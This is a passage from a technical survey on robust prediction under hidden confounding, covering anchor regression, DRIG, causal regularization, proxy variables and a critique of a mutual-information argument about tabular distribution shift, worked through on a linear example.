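Data from several environments can show how a shift moves inputs and outcomes together, information the ball methods lacked. If the training environments differ in the hidden confounder, a penalty built from those differences can protect against much larger shifts of the same kind. The data don't show how large a future shift will be, or what happens in directions where the training environments never differed.

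### Anchor regression

Suppose the households in the worked example come from many regions, and the average of U differs between regions. The survey records each household's region but not U. In regions where U is one unit higher on average, X is one unit higher and Y is three units higher. Comparing regional averages therefore gives the 3-to-1 ratio needed for the Wasserstein ball.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turn this comparison into a training objective. An anchor variable A is a recorded outside source of variation, such as a region, a year or an experimental batch. It may influence X, Y and the hidden variables, but none of them may influence it. (If families moved to a state in order to qualify for food stamps, the state would not be a proper anchor.) The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of A explains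 and a remainder, and minimises

mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part explained by A.

When the anchor is a set of regions, the explained part is the average error in each region. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ERM. When γ is above 1, the method penalizes an error shared by a whole region more than errors that differ between neighbours. As γ grows without limit, the method chooses the slope to bring every region's average error to zero. At γ = 0 it ignores differences between regions.

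To fit the model, one centres the data, multiplies the regional averages of X and Y by √γ, leaves each household's deviation from its regional average unchanged, and runs least squares on the result. With γ = 19, this stretches the differences between regions by a factor of about 4.4. The fitted model uses only X, so it can make predictions for regions outside the training data.

For the worked example, let U = A + W, where A and W are independent with mean 0 and variance ½, so that the anchor supplies half of U's variance. Everything else stays the same, and ERM still gives b = 2. The error is

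Y − bX = (3 − b)A + (3 − b)W + (1 − b)V + e,

and only the first term depends on the anchor. The objective is therefore

½(1 + γ)(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

which is lowest at b = (5 + 3γ)/(3 + γ). With γ = 19, the objective is 10(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1, which is the risk formula for test B, where the mean of U rises from 0 to 3. The slope is 31/11, or about 2.82, and the risk on test B is about 4.6, compared with 12 for ERM. No other slope does better on that test.

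| γ | Slope | Training risk | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 (ERM) | 2 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 23.75 |
| 19 | 2.82 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 34.1 |
| No limit | 3 | 5 | 5 | 41 |

Every value of γ above 1 improves on ERM in test B, even one that is far too high, whereas every positive radius of the quadratic-kernel ball and the X-only Wasserstein ball worsens performance there. The gain on test B comes with worse performance on test C, where the variance of V rises, a shift that did not appear in the data from the regions.

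### The theorem behind the penalty

Anchor regression is a form of DRO that learns its ambiguity set from the data. The main theorem assumes a linear structural causal model in which the anchor adds a shift to some of the variables. At test time, a new shift replaces the anchor's contribution. This shift must act in the same directions as the anchor did, be independent of the noise, and have a mean square in any direction of at most γ times what the anchor produced in training. The worst-case risk over all such shifts equals the penalised objective.

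In the example, the theorem can be proved by replacing A with a new shift v, which makes the risk (3 − b)² E[v²] plus terms that don't involve v. The largest permitted E[v²] is γ/2, which gives the objective above. On test B, v has mean 3 and variance ½, so E[v²] = 9.5 = 19 × ½, and the test distribution lies on the edge of the set for γ = 19. The cross terms vanish only because the shift is independent of the noise, and Yang and colleagues identify this independence as the condition the theorem relies on.

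The theorem covers confounder shift because the anchor may act directly on a hidden variable. Instrumental-variable regression, the standard way to estimate a causal effect despite hidden confounding, has a stricter requirement, that the instrument influence X and be connected to Y only through X. If the anchor does not meet this requirement, we can no longer recover the causal slope, but the guarantee on predictions still holds.

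The objective equals the training risk plus ½(γ − 1)(3 − b)². The penalties of the ball methods, such as ε(1 + b²) for the quadratic kernel, always pull the slope towards zero. The anchor penalty pulls it towards the value at which the anchor has no effect on the error, which is 3 here. In the earlier variant with Y = X − U + e, a change in U moves X but not Y, so the penalty is ½(γ − 1)b², which pulls the slope towards zero. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which case applies, since the regional averages show it.

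If the anchor supplies half the variance of V instead of U, the same calculation gives

b = (7 + γ)/(3 + γ),

which falls from 2 towards the causal slope of 1 as γ grows. Regions now differ by one unit of Y for each unit of X, and the anchor is a valid instrument. With γ = 19 the slope is 13/11, or about 1.18. It scores about 4.6 on test C and about 34 on test B, the reverse of the earlier result. So robust prediction and causal estimation lead to the same model only when the environments differ in the right variable. A simulation in *Anchor regression* gives the same warning. When the hidden confounder shifted, the true causal coefficient predicted worse than ordinary least squares at every shift strength.

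### What the analyst still has to supply

The direction of the shift can be estimated from the training data, but γ cannot. Tuning γ on held-out training data would lead back to ERM (γ = 1), as would tuning the radius of a ball.

*Anchor regression* also shows that, if all the variables are jointly normal, the method minimises a quantile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor, and γ determines which quantile. For the 95% quantile, γ is 3.84, the same number as in the formula for the Wasserstein radius. Someone who expects new regions to resemble the old ones and wants to do well in 95% of them would choose this value, which gives a slope of about 2.4 in the example. A γ of 19 corresponds to a region so extreme that only about one in 76,000 would be more extreme. Test B is that far outside the training data, and the model succeeds there because the example is linear everywhere.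 Real relationships may become nonlinear well before that point.

The regions also have to isolate the shift of interest. Suppose V is one unit higher wherever U is one unit higher. Then X rises by 2 and Y by 4, the anchor's effect on the error is (4 − 2b)A, and the method returns b = 2 for every γ. This solution guards against future regions where U and V change together in this way, but it does no better than ERM on test B.

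If V is instead one unit lower wherever U is one unit higher, X does not change. The regional error is then 2A for every slope, so no choice of γ will reduce it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' projectability condition requires that some set of coefficients remove the anchor's effect, and analysts can test this on the training data. Food-stamp rules might well fail the condition. Two states with similar families but different income limits would have nearly the same recorded inputs, yet different numbers of families receiving food stamps, so no reweighting of those inputs could account for the difference.

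### When environments differ in spread

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. Suppose there are two equally large environments in which U has mean zero, but its variance is ½ in one and 1½ in the other. In the drone example, this could happen if two makers have the same average workmanship but one is less consistent. Every environment average is zero, so the anchor explains none of the error and anchor regression returns the ERM slope for any γ.

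Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that also uses the variances. They call it distributional robustness via invariant gradients, or DRIG. One environment serves as the reference, and the method minimises

reference risk + γ × the weighted average of (each environment's risk − the reference risk).

With the more consistent maker as the reference, its risk is ½(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. The other maker's risk is higher by (3 − b)². The two have equal weights, so the objective is

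½(1 + γ)(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

the same as anchor regression had with regional averages. DRIG with γ = 19 therefore gives 31/11 and a risk of 4.6 on test B, from environments in which anchor regression finds nothing to use.

Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG and anchor regression coincide if the environments differ only in their means, and that DRIG protects against strictly more directions if some variances also change. DRIG's worst-case theorem resembles the one for anchor regression, assuming a linear model with the same coefficients in every environment and allowing additive shifts to the inputs, the outcome and the hidden variables. The name refers to the limit of large γ, at which the loss has the same average gradient across the environments as in the reference environment.

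The reference has to be the quieter environment. If an analyst picked the less consistent maker by mistake, the objective would be

½(3 − γ)(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

which has no minimum once γ exceeds 5, because ever steeper slopes make it ever more negative. The original paper requires the reference shifts to be no larger than the weighted average of all the shifts, in every direction.

Removing the need for a reference is one of the aims of Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*. Their method takes two environments and compares the averages of X², XY and Y². With one input, it divides the difference in the average of XY by the difference in the average of X². For the two drone makers this is 3/1 = 3. The method then adds a penalty on the squared distance between b and this value, weighted by the size of the difference in X². Because the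 size is always positive, it doesn't matter which maker comes first. (With several inputs, the method makes the same correction separately for each independent direction in which the environments differ.)

The resulting objective is the pooled risk plus (γ/2)(b − 3)². ERM now corresponds to γ = 0 instead of γ = 1, and γ = 18 gives b = 31/11.

The theorem for this method doesn't assume a causal model, a linear relation between X and Y, or the absence of hidden confounding. Under the theorem, the objective equals the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments stay below a bound derived from the two environments. Test B meets the bound with equality at γ = 18. I think the theorem mostly replaces the usual strong assumptions with another one, that the test distribution lies in this set. Whether a new drone maker falls inside the set depends on how its data arise, and test C falls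 outside at every γ. A causal model such as the one behind DRIG at least gives a reason to expect future shifts to resemble past ones.

Berarducci and colleagues distinguish robustness from causality. Their penalty pulls towards the causal slope only under extra conditions, one of which is that the average product of X and the causal model's error is the same in both environments. In the example, that average is 2E[U²], which is 1 for one maker and 3 for the other, so the condition fails. The method correctly moves towards a slope of 3 instead, which removes the effect of U.

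### Extensions with other kinds of data

Several methods change what the environments have to provide.

Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, add a penalty when the derivative of the error with respect to the model's parameters differs between environments. They assume that hidden confounding contributes equally to that derivative in every environment, and they connect the penalty to a worst case over affine combinations of the training distributions. The weights add up to 1 but may be negative, so a combination can lie outside the range of the data. For the two drone makers, weights of 9.5 and −8.5 give an average U² of 9.5 × 1.5 − 8.5 × 0.5 = 10, and the combined risk equals the risk on test B. Group DRO doesn't allow negative weights, so its average U² cannot exceed 1.5. The derivatives agree at b = 3, but this slope is not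 causal because the assumption about confounding does not hold when U itself shifts.

**Robust instrumental variables.** Wasserstein DRIVE, by Qu and Kwon (2024), places a Wasserstein ball around the parts of X and Y that an instrument explains, which gives a square-root version of ridge regression on those parts. The main theoretical result is that the estimate can converge to the causal coefficients even if the penalty does not shrink as data accumulate. In the example with an anchor on V, the objective is |1 − b|/√2 + r√(1 + b²). The first term has a corner at b = 1, so the minimum stays at the causal slope for any r below 1. This slope is useful for test C but has a risk of 41 on test B.

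Šola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) extend the guarantee for shifts of limited size to nonlinear models. They use representation learning, which tries to recover a small set of underlying factors from the recorded inputs. The guarantee therefore depends on recovering those factors well enough for the shifts to take a simple form.

**Unlabelled data.** An anti-causal method presented at ICML 2026 learns the shift directions from inputs alone. It assumes that Y causes X and that environments disturb X without changing Y. Any difference in average X between environments is then a nuisance that the model should become less sensitive to. A confounder shift breaks this assumption. In the worked example, unlabelled data would show that X differs between regions but not that Y differs by three times as much. The penalty would therefore be proportional to b² instead of (3 − b)² and would shrink the slope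 towards zero, as the ball methods did.

Yang and colleagues create artificial environments from a single dataset, so they don't need environment labels. They assume that Y equals a function of X plus noise, and that the noise is independent of the function's value. The true function then has the same average squared error at every predicted value. Other functions' errors usually vary with the prediction, so one can detect a wrong function by reweighting the data according to its predictions and checking whether its average squared error changes.

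Checking the cases with predictions below each possible threshold is enough. The method squares the discrepancy at each threshold, averages over thresholds and adds the result to the ordinary risk as a penalty. Singling out the causal function requires an extra orthogonality condition.

These assumptions allow some hidden confounding, but not the kind in the worked example, where the causal slope leaves an error of 2U + e that is correlated with X. By the formula used for marginal DRO, only b = 2 has the same mean squared error at every value of X. ERM already passes the check, so the penalty leaves it unchanged, and the method scores 12 on test B. Its guarantee applies to covariate shifts that follow the prediction. When several environments are available, Yang and colleagues combine the new penalty with DRIG. On a gene-expression dataset, this combination had the lowest worst-case error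 in most settings.

### Shifts that no training environment showed

When there are many inputs, data from a few environments can reveal only a few of the directions in which the inputs might shift. Kostin and colleagues study how well any method could do when a new environment also shifts the inputs in other directions.

In their linear model of shifted inputs, described earlier, write η for the noise in X, ξ for the correlated noise in Y and β* for the causal coefficients. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of η, let c be the covariance between η and ξ, and let M be an upper bound on the second moments of the test shift. If all of these were known, the best robust coefficients would be

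β* + (M + Σ)⁻¹c.

The second part is the predictive power that X gains by carrying information about the confounder. A larger M makes that information less reliable and brings the coefficients closer to the causal ones. In the worked example, β* = 1, Σ = 2 and c = 2. Without a shift, the slope is 1 + 2/2 = 2, which is the ERM slope. For test C, M = 9 and the slope is 1 + 2/11 = 13/11, as before.

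The training data determine β* only along the directions in which the environments shifted. In any other direction, different values of β* fit the training data equally well, because a change in the correlation between η and ξ can offset the change in β*. Each value implies a different risk under the test shift. Kostin and colleagues therefore define the worst-case robust risk as the highest risk over every causal model that fits the training distributions and every shift permitted under that model.

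This quantity would be infinite if β* could be anything, so they assume a limit C on its length. The risk then has three parts, which their conference slides label as a reference risk, an invariance term and a non-identifiability term:

- the ordinary risk in an unshifted reference environment;
- γ times a penalty for departing from the causal coefficients along directions seen in training;
- γ′ × (K + the length of the model's coefficients along the unseen directions)².

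Here γ′ is the size of the unseen shift, and K is the greatest possible length of the unknown part of β*, given C.

The middle term serves the same purpose as anchor regression. The last term resembles the Wasserstein penalty, because relying less on a direction is the only protection when there is no information about it. If the unseen shift is large enough, the best model does not use the unseen directions at all.

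A single environment of the worked example shows how the last term behaves. No shift has been seen, so there is no middle term. If the analyst assumes that the causal slope lies between −3 and 3, the worst-case robust risk is

2(b − 2)² + 3 + γ′(3 + |b|)².

The best slope falls as γ′ grows and reaches zero at γ′ = 4/3. Test C corresponds to γ′ = 9, where ERM's ceiling is 3 + 9 × 25 = 228 and a slope of zero lowers it to 11 + 9 × 9 = 92. The causal slope is −3 in the worst case, but its true value is 1. The actual risks on test C are 12 for ERM and 20 for the zero slope, so the caution helps only if the truth is close to the worst case.

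Anchor regression and DRIG become suboptimal because they penalize only the directions that shifted in training. In other directions, they keep the coefficients that help prediction in training, including the part that comes from the confounder. Their worst-case risk therefore grows with γ′ at a rate proportional to (K + L)², where L is the length of those coefficients, while the best achievable risk grows at a rate proportional to K². In the one-input example, each extra unit of γ′ adds 25 to the worst-case risk of ERM or anchor regression and 9 to that of the zero slope. Anchor regression remains optimal for very small unseen shifts, but when the test contains only new directions, its risk grows no more slowly than ERM's.

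### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on gene activity measured in single cells, some of which had one gene suppressed. The processed data contain 162,751 cells and 622 genes. They kept the 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and predicted each from the three others most strongly related to it.

Each target gene had three training sets, each combining 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had been suppressed. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from interventions on the other two input genes, and the rest came from the same intervention as in training. The tests also varied the strength of the shift by selecting cells closer to or further from the untreated average.

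| Share of test cells with an unseen intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error |
| 33%, 67% and 100% | Both did worse than ordinary least squares; the new method did best, by a margin that grew with the share |

The paper reports the errors only as curves, with the axis labeled from 0.1 to 0.5 in the 2024 conference version. Each point averages 84 cases, from 28 target genes and three training sets. As the shift became stronger, the errors of anchor regression and DRIG rose considerably, while the new method's error stayed fairly stable.

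This is good evidence that anchor regression and DRIG can do harm outside the directions they were trained on, since the ranking reversed even when only a third of the interventions were unseen. It is weaker evidence of how much harm to expect, because both methods used γ = 50 throughout. That is a strong penalty to base on 20 cells, and a smaller γ would have kept them closer to least squares. The new method's settings were also fixed, at γ = 50 and K = 1, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose them.

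### A shift in the confounder itself

The model of Kostin and colleagues allows hidden confounding but rules out a shift in U by keeping the joint distribution of η and ξ fixed. They note that DRIG permits shifts in the outcome and hidden variables, but they exclude such shifts because the identification results they build on cover only shifts in the inputs. The gene experiment has the same restriction because each intervention suppressed one of the inputs.

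The restriction matters even when the training environments appear to cover every direction. Suppose they differ only in V. With a single input, X has then shifted in the only direction it can, so the method finds no unseen directions and drops its last penalty. It then coincides with anchor regression and gives 13/11 for a shift of the size in test C. Test B raises the average of X² from 2 to 11, just as test C does, so it counts as an equally large shift in a familiar direction. Yet the model scores about 34 on test B, while ERM scores 12. Test B differs in how Y responds when X moves, which a list of directions in X cannot show.

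Anchor regression and DRIG are proven to protect against shifts in the confounder under linear models with stable effects, provided that the training environments varied the confounder in the same direction as the shift. Without such variation, the results of Kostin and colleagues do not establish the best achievable risk or which method comes closest to it. Extending them to this case would require a limit on how far Y can move for each unit that U moves X. Environments that differ only in V would not help set that limit, because they reveal the causal slope of 1 but leave the 3 unknown.

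## Why can training on every available variable beat robust and invariant methods?

Ordinary training on every available variable can beat robust and invariant methods because some of those variables carry information about the hidden confounder. A model that can infer the confounder's value depends less on how common that value was in training. Results on real data fit this explanation, although the best-known mathematical argument for it contains an error. The extra variables can also make predictions worse, for instance if the confounder's effect on the outcome changes.

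One more variable is enough to show this in the worked example. Keep X = U + V and Y = X + 2U + e, and suppose the data also include

S = U + N,

where N is standard normal noise, independent of everything else. S is a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden confounder. For drones, a maker's warranty claims might be a proxy for its workmanship. S has no effect on Y, so an analyst who kept only the causes of Y would discard it.

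In training, the best guess of U from X and S is (X + S)/3. Least squares therefore converges to

X + 2(X + S)/3 = (5/3)X + (2/3)S.

The error is (2/3)(U − V − N) + e, which gives

risk = (4/9)(E[U²] + E[V²] + E[N²]) + 1.

The training risk falls from 3 to 2.33. On test B, where the mean of U rises from 0 to 3 and E[U²] is 10, the risk falls from 12 to 6.33. On test C, E[V²] rises to 10 instead, so the risk is also 6.33. With k proxies of the same quality, the training risk is 1 + 4/(k + 2), and the risk on either test is 1 + 4(k + 11)/(k + 2)².

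| Inputs | Training | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| X and one proxy | 2.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| X and five proxies | 1.57 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| X and ten proxies | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

A robust method that only chooses a slope on X cannot keep the risk below 12 on both tests. Anchor regression with γ = 19 has a risk of 4.6 on test B, lower than least squares with one proxy, but 34 on test C. The two approaches also work together: if anchor regression uses S as well as X, its weights are about 1.95 and 0.95, and its risk is 2.9 on test B and 11.0 on test C.

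### When a proxy does harm

A proxy helps only if its relation to the confounder stays fairly stable. Suppose U and V stay as in training but the noise N in S becomes more variable, perhaps because the makers change how they count warranty claims. By the formula above, the model with the proxy does worse than the model without it once the variance of N exceeds 2.5. At a variance of 10, its risk is 6.33, compared with 3 for the model that uses X alone.

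The other danger is a change in the confounder's effect. If the coefficient of U in the equation for Y changes from 2 to −2, the model with the proxy has a risk of 13, because the proxy made it rely more heavily on the relation between U and Y, which then reversed. ERM on X alone has a risk of 11, and the causal slope has a risk of 5.

*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist, 2026) warns about this kind of reliance, because flexible methods may learn associations that come from hidden confounders instead of stable signals. Its method shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, since those directions carry much of the confounding when a confounder affects many inputs. With ten proxies in the worked example, the direction of greatest variation is close to U itself. Shrinking it would limit the damage if U's effect reversed, but would give up much of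 the proxies' benefit on test B.

### Results on eight real datasets

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding explains why ordinary training on tabular data often matches or beats methods designed for new environments, and why it does better with all the inputs than with the causal ones alone. They used eight of the TableShift datasets.

The comparison included two invariant methods, which look for a relation that holds across environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments. The comparison also included an ordinary neural network, group DRO and XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

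The slides for *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference talk by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, give these average accuracies in per cent. The last three columns are for new environments. "Arguably causal" inputs plausibly influence the outcome, but the evidence is uncertain or the influence may run both ways.

| Method | Training environments, all inputs | Causal inputs only | Arguably causal inputs added | All inputs |
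|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Restricting XGBoost to causal inputs lowered its accuracy by 7.1 points in new environments but by only 4.0 points, from 85.2% to 81.2%, in the training environments. The additional inputs therefore made it more robust as well as more accurate. However, nearly all of the gain came from the arguably causal inputs. Adding the remaining inputs raised XGBoost's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of the neural network and group DRO. These results are good evidence against discarding inputs merely because their causal role is uncertain, but much weaker evidence for including inputs that clearly don't cause the outcome, like S in the example.

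Group DRO trains a neural network, so the fair comparison is with the ordinary neural network, which led it by 1.0 point, rather than with XGBoost, which led it by 4.7. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, but tuning did not change the results much. With tuned settings on five of the datasets, the neural network scored 80.9%, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%.

XGBoost may lead for reasons that have little to do with confounding. The follow-up paper *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy, Verma and colleagues, 2026) mentions several existing explanations for boosting's success, including lower variance, feature selection and its handling of missing variables. V-REx was less accurate in its training environments than in new ones, which suggests that it often failed to fit the data at all. IRM and V-REx also do not represent every invariant method. For example, *Boosted Control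 Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026) develops one specifically for data with hidden confounding.

The exact figures are also uncertain. An online summary of the conference paper, *[Paper Note] When Shift Happens*, reports 72.9% for XGBoost and 62.8% for IRM with all inputs. It still shows the same pattern, with XGBoost gaining 8.5 points from the arguably causal inputs and 0.1 from the rest.

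Ordinary training can also do well when the pooled data already contain large shifts. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) proves that ERM can then perform about as well as invariant prediction under certain conditions. In the worked example, if the training environments varied enough in U to make E[U²] equal 10 overall, ERM on X alone would give a slope of 31/11, the same slope that anchor regression gave on the original data with γ = 19. Another explanation, from critics of the benchmarks, is that the test sets lack the shifts that invariant methods guard against.

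### The argument from information theory

Reddy and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about mutual information. Mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits of information that A provides about B, and it is zero if they are independent. I(A; B | C) is the same quantity when C is already known.

Let E be the environment, F the features that a model extracts from the inputs, Y the outcome, and Ŷ the model's prediction. The goal is to maximise I(Y; Ŷ), the information that the prediction carries about the outcome. Since Ŷ depends only on F, this equals I(Y; F) minus a residual, I(F; Y | Ŷ), which is the information about the outcome that is in the features but not in the prediction.

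Adding up information in two different orders then gives two expressions for I(Y; F):

I(Y; F) = I(F; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | F)

I(Y; F) = I(F; Y | E) + I(F; E) − I(F; E | Y).

Reddy and colleagues average the two. Conditional informativeness, I(F; Y | E), is their name for the information that the features carry about the outcome within an environment. The other four terms measure how the environments differ: label shift I(Y; E), concept shift I(Y; E | F), feature shift I(F; E) and variation I(F; E | Y). Everything up to this point is correct.

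They then claim that the four shift terms cancel under hidden confounding if X causes Y or Y causes X, which leaves

I(Y; Ŷ) = conditional informativeness − residual.

For the case where X causes Y, the proof uses two inequalities: variation is at least as large as feature shift, and label shift is at least as large as concept shift. But subtracting one expression for I(Y; F) from the other gives

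I(F; E | Y) − I(F; E) = I(Y; E | F) − I(Y; E).

The first inequality makes the left side zero or positive, and the second makes the right side zero or negative, so both can hold only if both sides are exactly zero. When Y causes X, the proof reverses both inequalities and the same problem arises. The simplified formula therefore holds only in a special case, which a hidden confounder does not guarantee.

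The worked example is a counterexample. Suppose, as in the section on anchor regression, that regional differences account for half of U's variance and that X is the model's only feature. For normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information in bits is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which gives the following values.

| Quantity | Confounder's effect on Y is 2 | Confounder's effect on Y is −1 |
|---|---|---|
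| Feature shift | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variation | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Label shift | 0.38 | 0 |
| Concept shift | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Conditional informativeness | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Actual information in the prediction | 0.94 | 0.21 |

The residual is zero in both columns because each prediction is a fixed multiple of X. The simplified formula therefore gives 0.74 bits instead of the true 0.94, and 0.29 bits instead of 0.21. The variation inequality fails in the first column, and the label-shift inequality fails in the second.

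Another weakness is the use of mutual information as the target, because it ignores errors that a simple relabelling of the predictions would fix. On test B, ERM's predictions are all 3 too low, but their mutual information with the outcome, measured within the test data, is still 0.94 bits, the same as in training.

### Do models need a separate relation for each environment?

Reddy and colleagues conclude from the simplified formula that generalisation requires learning environment-specific relations instead of relying only on invariant ones. The 2026 abstract still describes this conclusion as proved, and the slides still contain the opposed inequalities. Even a correct formula would not establish the conclusion. Within an environment, features that discard part of X can never carry more information about Y than X itself does, so maximising conditional informativeness favours keeping every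 input, but it doesn't require a different model for each environment.

Reddy and colleagues also illustrate the claim with a simulation based on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. The confounder's values do not overlap between environments, and a linear regression recovers the correct relation when its inputs include information about the environment.

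A variant of the worked example shows how this can happen. Let Y = X − 2U + e, and suppose U is −3 throughout one region and 3 throughout another of equal size. Within each region, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. In the pooled data, the slope is (10 − 18)/10 = −0.8, because the region with higher average X has lower average Y. Each region's average X equals U, so if we add it as a second input, least squares gives Y = X − 2 × (regional average) and the risk falls from 4.6 to 1. The same equation works in a new region where U is 6, even though U never took that value in training.

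Reddy and colleagues are right that the relation between X and Y alone differs between regions. But the same equation predicts well in every region, because the regional average is a proxy for U and the relation between Y and the pair (X, U) doesn't change. The example therefore supports giving the model information about its environment, but it isn't an argument against invariance in general.

### An impossible measurement

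The 2025 version of the paper also measured the four kinds of shift in the real datasets, and concluded from their presence that the confounder had shifted. It reported concept shift of between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets. These values are impossible, because every TableShift task has a yes-or-no outcome, which contains at most 1 bit of information.

The identity above gives a second check on the food stamps results, for which the paper reported a variation of 0.126, a feature shift of 0.108 and a label shift of 0.030. Concept shift should then be 0.030 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048, but the reported value was 2.118. The discrepancy probably comes from the method used to estimate mutual information from a sample, which is difficult with many inputs and a mix of continuous and yes-or-no variables. The code that Reddy and colleagues released for the 2026 version uses the same kind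 of estimator and still includes a script for this table. Neither the code's instructions nor the slides mention a correction.

Even accurate measurements would not have shown whether the confounder had shifted, because Test C changes the distributions of X, Y, Y given X and X given Y without any shift in the confounder.

Neither the accuracy results nor the central idea about proxies depends on these estimates or on the faulty theorem. The idea about proxies follows from the point made at the start that if the inputs reveal U completely, a change in how common its values are leaves P(Y | inputs) unchanged. In the example with regional differences, adding S reduces concept shift from 0.18 to 0.11 bits. Reddy and colleagues present this reduction as a general result, but their argument relies on learning another variable reducing mutual information, which is only usually true. Learning another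 variable can also increase mutual information, as in the column for an effect of −1, where the outcome is unrelated to the region until one learns X.

### Learning the confounder from a single proxy

A model that knew which value of the confounder applied to each case could use a separate rule for each value. Prashant and colleagues try to approximate this for a confounder with a few distinct values. Their method needs a proxy during training but not afterwards. It works in three steps:

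1. A neural network learns to predict the proxy from X by way of a small set of categories. The categories stand for the values of U, so this step estimates P(U | X).
2. A mixture of experts learns to predict Y. Each expert is a model for one value of U, and P(U | X) determines how much weight each expert receives.
3. In the new environment, the method uses unlabelled inputs to estimate how common each value of U has become, then adjusts the weights.

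In the earlier food-stamp example, the experts would predict rates of 60% under the generous rule and 10% under the strict one. If the generous rule becomes a quarter as common and the strict rule four times as common, the weights change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, and the prediction drops from 50% to the correct 20%. ERM would still predict 50%.

The theorem behind the first step has three main conditions.

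**The proxy must be unrelated to X once U is known.** Prashant and colleagues borrow an example in which X is participation in a social programme, Y is a child's cognitive ability, U is the family's socioeconomic status, and the proxies for U are the father's occupation and the family's income. Even in this example the condition is doubtful, because a programme may use income directly to decide who can participate.

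**The proxy must distinguish all the values of U.** It needs at least as many values as U has, and its distribution given any one value of U can't be a mixture of its distributions given the others.

For each value of U, there must be some x such that U takes that value with probability at least η given X = x, where η is above one half. The error in P(U | X) is then at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is zero at η = 1.

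An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose a proxy equals 1 for 80% of families under the generous rule and 30% under the strict one. If some kinds of families always live under the generous rule and others always live under the strict one, the share with a proxy of 1 ranges from 30% to 80% across kinds of families. The ends of that range are the proxy's rates under the two rules, so a share of 55% means that half the families of that kind live under the generous rule. But if the probability of living under the generous rule ranges only from 10% to 90%, the observed shares range from 35% to 75%. The data would look the same if 35% and 75% were the proxy's rates under the two rules. An analyst who assumed so would put the probability of living under the generous rule at 100% for families where it is really 90%.

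Prashant and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable for high-dimensional data, since η approaches 1 as the number of informative inputs grows. But the method is also less necessary in that case. If the inputs reveal U for almost every case, a shift in U barely changes P(Y | X), so an ordinary model with enough data should also predict well after the shift.

The theorem also concerns only P(U | X), not the experts. If four in five families at an income level live under the generous rule, an overall rate of 50% is consistent with expert predictions of 60% and 10%, but also with 50% and 50%. Distinguishing these possibilities requires more information, such as data on similar families who nearly all live under one rule.

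A second version of the method uses data from several sources, with the source of each record as the proxy. For example, a health centre might have its own labelled records and unlabelled records from other centres with different mixes of patients. The proxy is then the centre each record came from. Both versions still require overlap, meaning that the labelled training data must include every value of U that occurs in the new environment.

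Prashant and colleagues report outperforming existing methods on synthetic and real data. Reddy and colleagues say their theory favours mixtures of experts, but the table in their slides doesn't include one, so it doesn't show whether such a mixture would beat XGBoost.

### Using unlabelled data from the new environment

Unlabelled inputs can show that something has changed without showing what. On test B, the average of X rises from 0 to 3 because U has risen, and the correct prediction becomes 2X + 3. If V had risen by 3 instead, the average of X would also have risen to 3, but the correct prediction would have been 2X − 3. Someone who has only X cannot tell which correction to make, and the wrong one leaves an error of 6 everywhere, which is worse than making no correction.

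In this example, the analyst can tell whether U or V has shifted by recording the proxy S in the new environment. The average of S also rises by 3 if U has shifted and stays at zero if V has. On test B, the analyst can then add 2 to the least-squares prediction from X and S, which reduces the risk from 6.33 to the training level of 2.33. This assumes that S still measures U in the same way.

Earlier proxy methods for domain adaptation use data of this kind. As Prashant and colleagues describe them, the 2023 method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues requires a proxy and a "concept" variable that links the inputs to the outcome. The 2024 method of Tsai and colleagues does not require the concept variable if several labelled environments include proxies. Both methods require data from the new environment during training, including proxies.

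*Generative Invariance* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2024) uses unlabelled inputs without a proxy and relies on a stronger assumption. In its model, Y = βX + error, the error has mean zero and may be correlated with X because of a hidden confounder. The stronger assumption is that the covariance K between X and the error is the same in training and test.

| Method | Extra training data | Data from the new environment |
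|---|---|---|
| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | One proxy with a few distinct values | Inputs, at prediction time |
| Prashant and colleagues, with several sources | Unlabelled inputs from other sources | Inputs, at prediction time |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | A proxy and a concept variable | Inputs and proxies, during training |
| Tsai and colleagues | Proxies in several labelled environments | Inputs and proxies, during training |
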